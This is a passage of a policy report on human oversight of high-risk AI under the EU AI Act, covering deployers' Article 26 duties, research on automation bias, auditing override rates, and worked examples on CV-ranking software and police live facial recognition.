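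The questions Boulanin and colleagues ask about a weapon's environment help to decide how tight the limits should be. In their account, predictability depends on the size of the area, who is present and how conditions may change during the attack. Observability depends on the survey beforehand and whether users can update it while the weapon runs. The logistics company can predict its day shift fairly well. It knows much less about the night shift if the agency sends different people every week, and it cannot observe the conditions there if nobody records when the scanners fail. Until it can observe them, it has good reason not to use the software on that shift.

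A deployer that wants to control its setting can write down the following before it starts:

- **Scope:** the sites, dates and hours, the groups of people, and the maximum number of cases. The ICRC's "scale of use" belongs here, because an error that a manager would notice among fifty workers can become routine among five thousand.
- **Evidence:** the vendor's test results for similar people and conditions, or the results of the deployer's own pilot.
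- **Outside cases:** what happens to people whom the system will not assess, and how long they will wait.
- **Changes that need a new decision:** for example a new site, a new group of workers, a different source of data or a sharp rise in volume.
- **Owner and expiry date:** the manager who approved the scope, and the day on which the approval ends.

The expiry date deals with slow changes that never trigger a new decision. If agency workers rise from 5% to 40% of the staff over three years, the manager has no reason in any single week to reconsider the approval. When the approval expires every twelve months, someone has to look at the figures to renew it, and the software stops if nobody does.

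## Control in use: what the deployer's overseers must be able to do

Once a deployer has decided where its software may run, Article 26 of the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for having someone watch it and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a consumer lender might use software to score loan applications, which is a high-risk use. The software recommends granting or refusing each loan, and a loan officer decides.

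### What Article 26 requires while the system runs

Article 26(2) requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act defines none of these words, but an auditor can test each of them. An officer who cannot explain why irregular income lowers a score lacks competence. If officers need a manager to countersign every override but no approval, they have less authority than their job description suggests. Support could mean enough time, access to the applicant's file or a senior colleague to ask. Article 26(3) leaves the lender free to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

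Article 26(5), in the European Commission's text, requires the lender to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If even correct use may present a risk, the lender must suspend the system and, without undue delay, inform the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The consolidated definitions in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* count a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination that results from the score could qualify.

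The monitoring duty is weaker for this lender in two ways. First, if the lender is a financial institution subject to EU rules on internal governance, complying with those rules counts as monitoring, even if they don't cover how loan officers use the score. Second, the duty to suspend refers to use "in accordance with the instructions". If the instructions require individual review and the officers skip it, the lender breaches Article 26(1), but on a literal reading it does not have to suspend the system.

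Article 26(6) requires the lender to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as it controls them, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise. A borrower whom the lender should have refused may take more than a year to default, and by then the log of the decision could be gone, so there is a good argument that the appropriate period for a credit system is longer than six months. The duty covers only what the software records, so if officers write their reasons in a separate file, Article 26(6) does not require the lender to keep it.

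### Training for everyone and competence for overseers

Article 4 of the Act covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its possible harm. It has applied since February 2025 to all providers and deployers, including those whose systems are not high-risk.

Since July 2026, companies have only had to support AI literacy, not guarantee it. According to Recital 8 of the amending regulation, a stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations that set common objectives.

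Article 26(2) did not change. A one-hour online course may satisfy Article 4, but from December 2027 Article 26(2) requires the people who oversee the credit software to have the necessary competence and training. Certificates of attendance alone give an auditor evidence of compliance with Article 4 but very little evidence of compliance with Article 26.

### What the Act leaves open

These articles do not specify how many overseers the lender needs or how long they should spend on each application. The Act sets a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match, and it sets no time per case for any system.

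The Act also does not specify how often overseers must have the opportunity to disagree. Article 14 requires that they can override an output, but a lender may comply on paper while setting targets that leave officers time to question only one recommendation a day. Finally, nobody has to check whether the officers catch errors. Article 26(5) concerns the operation of the system and does not mention the people overseeing it, so the lender could track the software's error rate every week without learning how many errors its officers noticed.

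The European standards are unlikely to answer these questions for deployers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight cover Articles 12 to 14, which bind providers. The Commission's guidelines are more promising, because the amended Article 96 requires them to cover Article 26.

Authorities can inspect a deployer, but an inspection may reveal little. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise and that intermittent checks are a poor way to oversee AI agents. They are writing about software that acts largely by itself, but an inspector who visits a lender once would have a similar problem, because the lender's officers are likely to read files more carefully that day.

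### Could a staffing formula work for software?

The weapons report's staffing formula, vehicles + payloads + 1, suits machines that each need a person's attention the whole time they run. The lender has only one scoring system, so the formula, applied literally, would give the same number of staff for fifty applications a week as for fifty thousand.

A civilian rule would have to account for the number of cases and the time each one takes, and the time is difficult to set because cases vary so much. An application from a salaried employee with one bank account may take three minutes, while one from a self-employed applicant with income from two countries may take forty. A legal minimum based on the average would be too long for the easy applications and far too short for the hard ones.

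People closer to the work could set a better caseload limit. The provider could put one in the instructions, which Article 26(1) obliges the lender to follow. The lender might object that Article 26(3) leaves staffing to it, and the wording gives that objection some support. Employees could also negotiate a limit, since Article 2(11) allows collective agreements that protect workers better where employers use AI. A limit that spares loan officers from overload might also help applicants.

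The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, expects each institution to limit operators' workload but lets it choose the limit. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether operators have a maximum workload for each shift, are free of other tasks while overseeing, and get a break after demanding decisions. The checklist is a self-assessment aid and does not test legal compliance, but a private lender could use most of it unchanged.

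The EDPS also wants more than one person to check each high-stakes decision independently. The second check adds little if the lender's second officer sees a colleague's approval before opening the file.

The "+ 1" in the formula, a safety officer who operates nothing, transfers best. Baum and Laux recommend something similar when the person who approves each decision is also supposed to oversee the system. In their layered structure, one person monitors individual decisions, while others review patterns across many decisions and check compliance with the rules. The lender could start with one employee who grants no loans and examines how the others decide.

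### Experiments on overseers

Even a well-staffed team may not notice errors. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

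First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. The researchers trained AI models on the results. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone or with advice from one of the versions, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

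Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair version and became a preference for men among those who used the generic version. The generic version also shifted choices against Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic, discriminatory one, although the researchers had warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warning was not enough to prevent discrimination, but the experiment cannot show whether it helped, because no group used the generic version without it.

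However, the professionals often overrode the software. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Some overrides reflected the professionals' own preferences for a gender or nationality, so oversight in this experiment added new discrimination as well as letting some of the software's through.

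The setting was artificial, in that bankers earned an average of €4.40 for choosing between strangers described by six characteristics, and no rejected applicant could complain. Real loan officers have more information and more to lose. But the follow-up interviews point to problems that a real workplace would share. The thirteen participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, asked for guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clear guidelines on overriding.

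Specialists also make mistakes with AI in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, with and without AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they changed their initial judgement of whether the figure was above or below 25% to match the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of the 560 assessments.

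Other research is more reassuring about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that found none. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found none all used experts on tasks from their own work. Loan officers may therefore be less prone to automation bias than the most alarming laboratory results suggest, if they have a reason to care about the answer.

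Adding a person can also make a good system worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) bases this point mainly on a review by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. If the credit software is more accurate than the loan officers, having them reconsider every score may reduce accuracy. The officers are then useful for noticing the particular cases in which the software fails, and for stopping it when something has gone wrong with the system as a whole.

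Few figures exist on how often people override systems at work, and Wilson and colleagues propose surveys to collect them. The available examples show that behaviour changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Megan Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. So a lender that measures overrides only in the month after launch could get a misleading figure.

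### What training, screens and workload change

Training seems to help people resist bad advice, but the evidence is indirect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Some of that gap may reflect who enters the academy rather than their training. The cadets were also not clearly better at accepting correct advice, and accepting it matters just as much to an applicant whom the software has assessed fairly.

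Professional experience alone offers limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. In its checklist, the EDPS therefore asks for exercises with the system's known failures. It also asks the institution to reconsider its oversight procedure after each update, because a software change can make earlier training obsolete. For the lender, this means training officers on last year's wrong refusals and repeating the exercise when the vendor changes the model.

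The design of the screen affects how much effort it takes to disagree with the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. The lender can measure this work by counting the steps needed to agree and to override. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a drop-down menu, a written reason and a manager's signature, tired or hurried reviewers will sometimes accept a recommendation they would otherwise override. Written reasons are useful for the audit, so the fairer design asks for a short one in both cases.

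Recording a first opinion before seeing the score is a sensible precaution, but it does not always stop people from wrongly deferring to the score. The pathologists had formed their own views and still gave up correct judgements.

Workload is the hardest of the three to judge. Under time pressure, the pathologists' rate of automation bias stayed at about 7%, but their errors seemed to become larger. The sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics. Cutting the caseload at a lender probably won't stop officers from deferring to the score, but they may make fewer serious mistakes and will have time to read the file.

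None of these measures gives an officer the power to disagree, and even an excellent interface will not help an officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts organisation before interface design when it discusses oversight, and the bankers' habit of putting the company first supports that priority.

### The overseer who takes the blame

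The weapons report describes operators who come to feel that the machine is responsible. The opposite also happens, when an organisation blames a person for a failure they could hardly have prevented and keeps using the faulty system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A human operator can be present without having effective control, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing assumed that pilots would handle situations that the aircraft's automatic stabiliser control, MCAS, could not. According to the EDPS, the pilots had too little training and information about MCAS, and hesitated or struggled to override it before the two fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019.

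An officer at the lender risks less blame by following the software than by overriding it, even when the software is wrong. If the officer grants a loan that the software advised against and the borrower defaults, the file shows who made the decision. If the officer confirms a wrong refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and nobody finds out. The EDPS describes this fear of consequences as a reason why people with formal authority do not use that authority.

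The AI Act places the duties on the lender, not on the individual officer, but it does not stop the lender from disciplining the officer or telling a court that a qualified employee reviewed the case. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents had substantial concerns about how to divide responsibility for algorithmic decisions.

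The checklist's remedy is a review of causes after each failure, "not scapegoating". Reviewers check how many files the officer had that day, what the screen displayed and whether colleagues made the same mistake. If four out of five officers would have missed the error, dismissing one of them will not prevent the next error.

### Why critics find this layer thin

Several critics argue that the law relies on overseers but specifies too little about them. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on the overseers' place in an organisation's governance. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether a person's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. Ben Green, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, argues that oversight policies let authorities adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility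 for the harm.

The EDPS gives an example of overseers without power. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Failures of oversight are also hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to show that automation bias has occurred. A loan applicant who suspects that an officer merely confirmed the score would find that very hard to prove. When fairness is at issue, even the right decision may be unclear. For example, the vendor may define fairness as equal error rates for men and women, while the lender's overseer looks for equal approval rates. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the vendor's interpretation binds the overseer, which the Act does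 not specify.

A nominal overseer may even reduce an applicant's protection. The GDPR has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing, and Wilson and colleagues expect most uses of AI to fall outside them because a person takes part. Credit is a partial exception because, as Baum and Laux note, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A lender whose officers always follow the score may therefore still fall under those rules, even if the officers sign each decision.

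The best defence of Article 26's vague wording is that a legislator cannot specify this duty in detail. A lender, an emergency call centre and an exam board need different people working at different speeds, so any number in the article would be wrong for most of them. The deployer knows its own staff and caseload. Vague wording also lets courts judge each case. A court could find that an office giving its overseers forty seconds per file fails to provide "necessary support", whereas a fixed minimum of thirty seconds would make that practice lawful.

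This explains why the Act sets no number, but not why deployers do not have to choose one. Article 9 covers products that vary just as much, yet it requires each provider to test its system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. EU lawmakers could have required each deployer to set and test a maximum caseload and a minimum share of errors that its overseers must catch. The EDPS checklist includes measures of this kind without fixing the figures. Critics are therefore right about the content of the duty, though it binds every deployer of a high-risk system.

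Even with better wording, supervision would not be a sufficient safeguard. Boulanin and colleagues want it combined with limits on the weapon and its surroundings, and the experiments give civilian deployers a reason to combine the two as well. For example, if a lender keeps unusual applications away from the software, its officers have fewer errors to find.

### Telling working oversight from nominal oversight

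Auditors often begin with the override rate, the share of recommendations that overseers reject. By itself it says little. It depends on three quantities:

$r = e h + (1 - e) f$

Here $r$ is the override rate, $e$ the share of recommendations that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong ones that the officer overrides, and $f$ the share of correct ones that the officer overrides. Two officers can have the same rate for very different reasons:

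| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations among them | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides in total | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 35 | 2 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 5 | 38 |
| Share of errors caught ($h$) | 70% | 4% |

Officer B overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often, as if picking files at random. A target such as "override at least 4%" would reward both officers equally. A very high override rate is also a bad sign. The EDPS considers that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly has a design problem and should not go into production until that problem is fixed.

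To estimate $h$ and $f$, the auditor needs to know which recommendations were wrong:

1. Write down what counts as an error. The hiring template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) names the risk that the software rates applicants below their actual suitability. The lender needs a similar sentence about creditworthiness, and a definition of fairness that its officers can apply.
2. Draw a sample from the logs. The EDPS mentions 10% as an example and wants both positive and negative outcomes in it. The sample must include cases in which the officer agreed with the software, because the missed errors are there.
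3. Have experienced officers decide these cases again without seeing the score or the earlier decision. If two of them independently reach a different result from the software, treat the recommendation as wrong. Cases on which they disagree with each other are useful for training but should not count against anyone.
4. Compare the results by officer and by group of applicants. Respondents told the Dutch regulator that some assessors follow the algorithm for certain groups and rely on their own judgement for others. An average can hide this completely.

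The EDPS also recommends regularly planting anomalies in the operators' work, if this harms neither their performance nor the people affected. The lender could add a fictitious application with an obvious error and remove it before paying out any money. This tests the operators' attention during routine work, which a trial before launch cannot do.

Repayment data are of limited help because they show which approved borrowers defaulted but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. Complaints fill part of this gap. Article 26(11) requires the lender to tell applicants that it uses the system, so they at least know what to complain about.

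The long-term trend matters even if the officers do well at first. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose idea of a dangerous case gradually comes to match the warning system's predictions. Such a clinician can still override an alert, but has lost some of the independence that makes the override valuable. The EDPS suggests rotating operators and periodically testing how they decide without the software. If a loan officer's unaided decisions resemble the score more closely every year, the officer may be learning from a good model or copying its mistakes. The deployer can tell which only by checking cases in which the model is known to be wrong.

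The remaining checks concern whether officers have the power to override and stop the system. The auditor can pick the last ten overrides and see whether each one changed the final decision, then look at what happened to the officers who overrode most often. The auditor can also ask an officer on the late shift to show how to halt the system. The EDPS wants operators to have "stop-the-line" authority without fear of reprisal. If the officer has to telephone a manager who has gone home, nobody on duty can stop the system, despite the lender's rule about stopping it.

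## Two worked examples: CV ranking by an employer and live facial recognition by police

A supermarket chain receives 400 job applications a day and buys software that ranks them. One employee works through the ranking for seven hours a day and decides whom to invite. All numbers about the chain are illustrative.

The software extracts information from each CV, compares it with the job description, scores the applicant and produces a shortlist. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into 488 questions for providers of such software. Their examples of evidence are also useful to auditors.

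### How long the reviewer has for each application

Seven hours are 25,200 seconds, which the chain can divide in several ways:

| Plan | Applications read per day | Time for each | Applications left unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 400 | 63 seconds | 0 |
| Cap the reviewer's load | 100 | 252 seconds | 300 |
| Read only the top of the ranking | 40 | 630 seconds | 360 |

The reviewer has 63 seconds to open each file, read it and record a decision, with no breaks. The cap gives the reviewer four times as long, but the chain then has to hire three more reviewers, close its vacancies earlier or leave 300 applications a day unread.

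The AI Act permits all three plans unless the instructions for use rule them out. If the instructions require a person to read every application before the chain rejects it, reading only the top 40 breaches Article 26(1). The Act requires a trained and supported reviewer, but it sets no minimum review time or share of rejections that a person must see.

Rejecting 360 applications unread is probably a bigger legal problem under the GDPR's rules on decisions based solely on automated processing. It also makes the reviewer's power to override much less useful. If the software wrongly ranks a good applicant 200th, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of the top 40 won't discover the mistake.

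An easy improvement is to read the top 40 and another 20 drawn at random from the rest, which leaves 420 seconds for each. The Act doesn't require this random sample. If 5% of the rejections are wrong, there is about a 36% chance that a day's sample will contain none of the wrong ones. Over a five-day week, with 100 sampled rejections, that chance falls below 1%.

### A job type that the vendor did not test

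Suppose the vendor tested the software on applicants for office jobs, and the chain starts using it for delivery drivers. Each kind of job has 400 applicants, of whom 20 are suitable. The software puts 18 of the 20 suitable office applicants in the top 40, but only 12 of the 20 suitable drivers. The reviewer still has 630 seconds for each file and sees nothing unusual, because the other eight suitable drivers are among the 360 applications that nobody reads.

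Who has broken the law depends on how the vendor worded the intended purpose. If the wording is "ranking applicants for office jobs", the chain has breached Article 26(1). If it is "ranking job applicants", the chain has followed the instructions and the fault is more likely the vendor's. The European Commission's text of Article 13(3) requires the instructions to state the tested accuracy. The chain should ask which job types that figure covers.

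The new use probably does not turn the chain into a provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, changing a system's purpose makes a deployer a provider only if the system was not high-risk before, and CV-ranking systems already are. A "substantial modification" would also make the chain a provider. Rewriting the scoring criteria for drivers might qualify, but uploading drivers' CVs probably would not. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question in June.

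Once the high-risk rules apply to recruitment software in December 2027, the amended Article 25 will require the original provider to tell a new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and to give it technical access for testing where relevant. Oddly, a chain that modifies the software will therefore be able to demand more information than one that runs it unchanged on a new group of people.

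The chain can still test the software itself. Punzi and colleagues suggest ablation tests, in which the tester removes one item from a CV and checks how the score changes. If removing the driving licence does not lower a driver's score, the score does not reflect the main qualification for the job.

### The employer's grid

| Moment and type of control | Measure | Who owes it | Proof to ask for |
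|---|---|---|---|
| Design, by design | Reduce scoring errors and bias | Vendor, Art. 9(5) | Results by group of applicants; ablation tests |
| Design, by context | State the job types and use suitable test data | Vendor, Arts. 10(4) and 13(3) | Job types in the test data, set beside the stated purpose |
| Design, in use | Let the reviewer open and move up any application | Vendor, Art. 14 | A demonstration with an application ranked 200th |
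| Deployment, by design | Choose the settings in the manual, such as no automatic rejections | Chain, Art. 26(1), if the manual specifies them | A dated export of the settings |
| Deployment, by context | Decide which vacancies the software may rank | Nobody, apart from the duty to stay within the manual | A signed scope decision and a pilot on past applications |
| Deployment, in use | Appoint and support the reviewer | Chain, Art. 26(2) | Training record, rota and seconds per file |
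| Use, by design | Keep reviewing the risks | Vendor, Art. 9(2) | Version history with a new test after each update |
| Use, by context | Keep the input data relevant and representative | Chain, Art. 26(4), as far as it controls them | Monthly counts by job type, language and file format |
| Use, in use | Monitor the system and suspend it if necessary | Chain, Art. 26(5) | Sampled rejections that a second person has read without seeing the score |

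The proof for the last cell may be hard to get. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events relevant to risk and monitoring, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. The chain's log therefore does not have to record who reviewed an application, so a buyer should require that record in the contract.

### The same software at two police sites

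Police at a festival in an EU city are looking for people suspected of serious crimes. Their software compares every face that passes a camera against a watchlist and raises an alert when two faces are similar enough. Officers then compare the images and decide whether to stop the person.

In this illustrative case, the software detects 90% of the wanted people who pass and wrongly raises an alert for one in every 1,000 faces. The police can put cameras at every entrance, or only at the one where they have reason to expect most of the suspects:

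| | Every entrance | One entrance |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Wanted people present | 10 | 8 |
| False alerts | 50 | 10 |
| True alerts | 9 | about 7 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 85% | 58% |

The last row follows from

$s = \frac{Nf}{Nf + Wd}$

where $N$ is the number of faces, $f$ the false alert rate, $W$ the number of wanted people present and $d$ the share of them that the software detects. The software, the officers and the size of the watchlist are the same in both columns. Only the context differs.

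At the narrower site, the police find about two fewer suspects, but they scan 40,000 fewer people and the software wrongly flags 40 fewer. The officers also have more time for each alert, since over five hours they would get one about every 17 minutes, compared with about every five minutes at the wider site.

This comparison has to keep the watchlist the same size because each extra image adds another chance of a false match. The High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) describes tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory in which the false alert rate was 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 images on the list and 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 images. If the festival software behaved the same way, cutting the list to a tenth of its size would reduce the false alerts at the single entrance from ten to one. About 12% of alerts would then be false, provided all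 eight suspects were still on the list. In this example, the choice of whom to look for matters more than the choice of site.

### What was missing in South Wales

South Wales Police had left both choices largely open. The force used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

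It did have other controls. An officer checked each possible match before anyone intervened, and the software immediately deleted the biometric data of people who did not match. Under the force's procedure, false alerts were also not supposed to exceed 1 in 1,000, the rate in the festival example. On a shopping street in Cardiff in December 2017, the system produced ten possible matches. Two were false, and the eight true ones led to two arrests.

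The court nevertheless ruled the use unlawful, because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. One category on the list was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could in effect cover anyone of interest to the police. On location, the force said in its documents only that it had tried the system at all types of event, from large sports and music events to indoor arenas. A commander of a certain rank usually took the decision, but this did not change the ruling.

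In the grid's terms, South Wales Police had control by design and control in use but lacked control by context. The case is weaker evidence that poor choices of context caused harm, because the judges rejected the argument that the two deployments were disproportionate and considered their effect on Edward Bridges, who brought the case, negligible. The force also lost on its data protection assessment and its equality duty (Tomlinson, 2020, *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*).

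The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but the judgment rested mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and also binds every EU member state. Police in the EU would have to comply with both Article 8 and the Act.

### How London filled the gap

London's Metropolitan Police adopted a policy in September 2024 that answers both questions. Officers may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence places a wanted person. Each use has its own rules for who may go on the watchlist. At a crime hotspot, for example, the watchlist may include people whom local police suspect of the types of offence common there. The cameras must be in the hotspot or on an access route within about 300 metres. An authorising officer must approve each deployment in writing,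 and a commander on the ground can end it at any time.

The High Court upheld this policy in April 2026. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered, including whether the policy is proportionate, which the claimants did not dispute.

The definition of a crime hotspot is loose. An area 300 to 500 metres across qualifies if its crime rate, or the rise in its crime rate, is in the top quarter for that police district. At least a quarter of a district therefore always qualifies, and up to half could, even if crime falls everywhere. The authorising officer still has to judge whether each deployment is proportionate, but this officer belongs to the force that wants to use the cameras.

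Police in the EU could not adopt the policy unchanged, because Article 5 requires approval from a court or an independent authority and allows only a few aims. An EU force could not, for example, search a crowd for ordinary theft suspects, which London's police may do.

### What the London figures add

The software in London makes far fewer mistakes than the one in the festival example. From January to 10 September 2024 it produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. In July 2024 the force raised the similarity score needed for an alert from 0.60 to 0.64 in two steps. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025, or about one in 250,000. The higher threshold probably contributed to the drop. It also makes the software more likely to miss wanted people,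 and nobody can count these misses from the alerts.

Even with so few errors, the number of alerts per face scanned depends heavily on the site. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment up to 16 October, all at the same threshold. The cameras in Brixton produced 25 alerts from 28,555 faces on 17 July, while those at Leicester Square produced one alert from 28,189 faces on 6 August. Both watchlists had about 18,000 images, and neither deployment produced a false alert.

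Results vary from day to day, so the totals for all the listed deployments at each place are a safer comparison. Three deployments in Brixton produced 75 alerts from about 109,000 faces, and four at Leicester Square produced 18 from about 111,000. The police scanned roughly four times as many people per alert at Leicester Square, so an auditor could reasonably ask why they returned there.

When hardly anyone on the watchlist passes the camera, most alerts are false even if the software is excellent. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One alert is too few to estimate a rate, but the result is consistent with the festival calculation.

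The choice of site also makes bias harder to assess. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of ten false alerts in London concerned people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. To judge this, an auditor would need to know the share of Black people among everyone scanned, which depends on where the police put the cameras.

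A low error rate also does not show how officers treat the people they stop. In February 2024 the software matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Under the later policy, an alert alone should not be sufficient grounds for arrest.

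### The police grid

For police in the EU, the grid looks like this:

| Moment and type of control | Measure | Who owes it | Proof to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, by design | Reduce false matches | Vendor, Art. 9(5) | Tests at the threshold and watchlist size that the police will use |
| Design, by context | Describe suitable crowds, lighting and camera positions | Vendor, Arts. 10(4) and 13(3) | Test conditions, set beside the planned sites |
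| Design, in use | Let officers compare the images and record who confirmed a match | Vendor, Arts. 12(3) and 14 | A trial alert from start to finish |
| Deployment, by design | Set the threshold as the manual says | Police, Art. 26(1), if the manual specifies it | A dated export of the settings |
| Deployment, by context | Limit the time, area and people sought | Police and the authorising body, Art. 5 and national law | The authorisation, the impact assessment and a reason for each name |
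| Deployment, in use | Assign trained officers | Police, Art. 26(2) | Training records and expected alerts per officer |
| Use, by design | Keep reviewing the risks | Vendor, Art. 9(2) | Error reports and new tests after updates |
| Use, by context | Stay within the authorised limits | Police, Art. 5 | Logged times and watchlist, camera positions, and the authorisation |
| Use, in use | Have two people confirm each match; monitor and suspend | Police, Arts. 14(5) and 26(5); national law may waive the second person | Names in the log and the outcome of every alert |

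Under the European Commission's text of Article 14(5), the exception in the last row exempts police systems from the two-person check where that check is disproportionate under EU or national law. An auditor should therefore look up national law before treating a single confirmation as a breach.

These rules also depend on the system being "remote", meaning that it identifies people without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Biometrics* excludes from this high-risk category a camera that checks for banned persons at a stadium entrance, because visitors actively step in front of it to get in. Moving a camera from the square to an entrance of this kind can therefore remove several entries from the grid.

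### Where the two grids differ

| Moment | Control by design | Control by context | Control in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Both: law | Both: law | Both: law |
| Deployment | Both: manual | Employer: manual or nobody. Police: law | Both: law, but nobody sets a caseload |
| Use | Both: law | Employer: law, for input data only. Police: law | Both: law, with a second person for the police unless national law waives it |

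"Manual" means a limit exists only if the provider's instructions contain one. A contract can add more, such as a pilot on past applications from drivers or a log that names the reviewer, but the chain has to negotiate for these.

The two cases differ most clearly in the middle cell. A court or independent authority examines the place, the hours and the people sought before the police switch on their cameras. The supermarket chain, by contrast, can extend its software from office staff to drivers without recording who made that decision, as long as the manual is broad enough to cover both.

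Requiring outside approval only from the police is justified because a false alert can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, and because people crossing a square, unlike job candidates, have not put themselves forward for assessment. These differences are no reason to leave the employer's cell empty, since the chain could fill it with a one-page scope decision.

Neither grid limits the caseload. At the festival, the police can reduce the caseload by choosing a narrower site. The chain's reviewer gets more time per application only if the chain hires more staff, accepts fewer applications or leaves more unread.

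## General-purpose AI and agents: when the provider cannot fix the context

The supermarket's CV software and the police cameras each do one job, so their vendors can at least describe the setting where they expect the software to be used. The vendor of a general-purpose system knows much less about the setting. One customer uses it to summarise contracts and another to sort job applications, and the vendor doesn't see either workplace before the sale.

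Agents make this harder. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using software tools, for example to search a mailbox, change a calendar or pay an invoice. It chooses the steps itself, and what they can affect depends on which accounts the customer connects.

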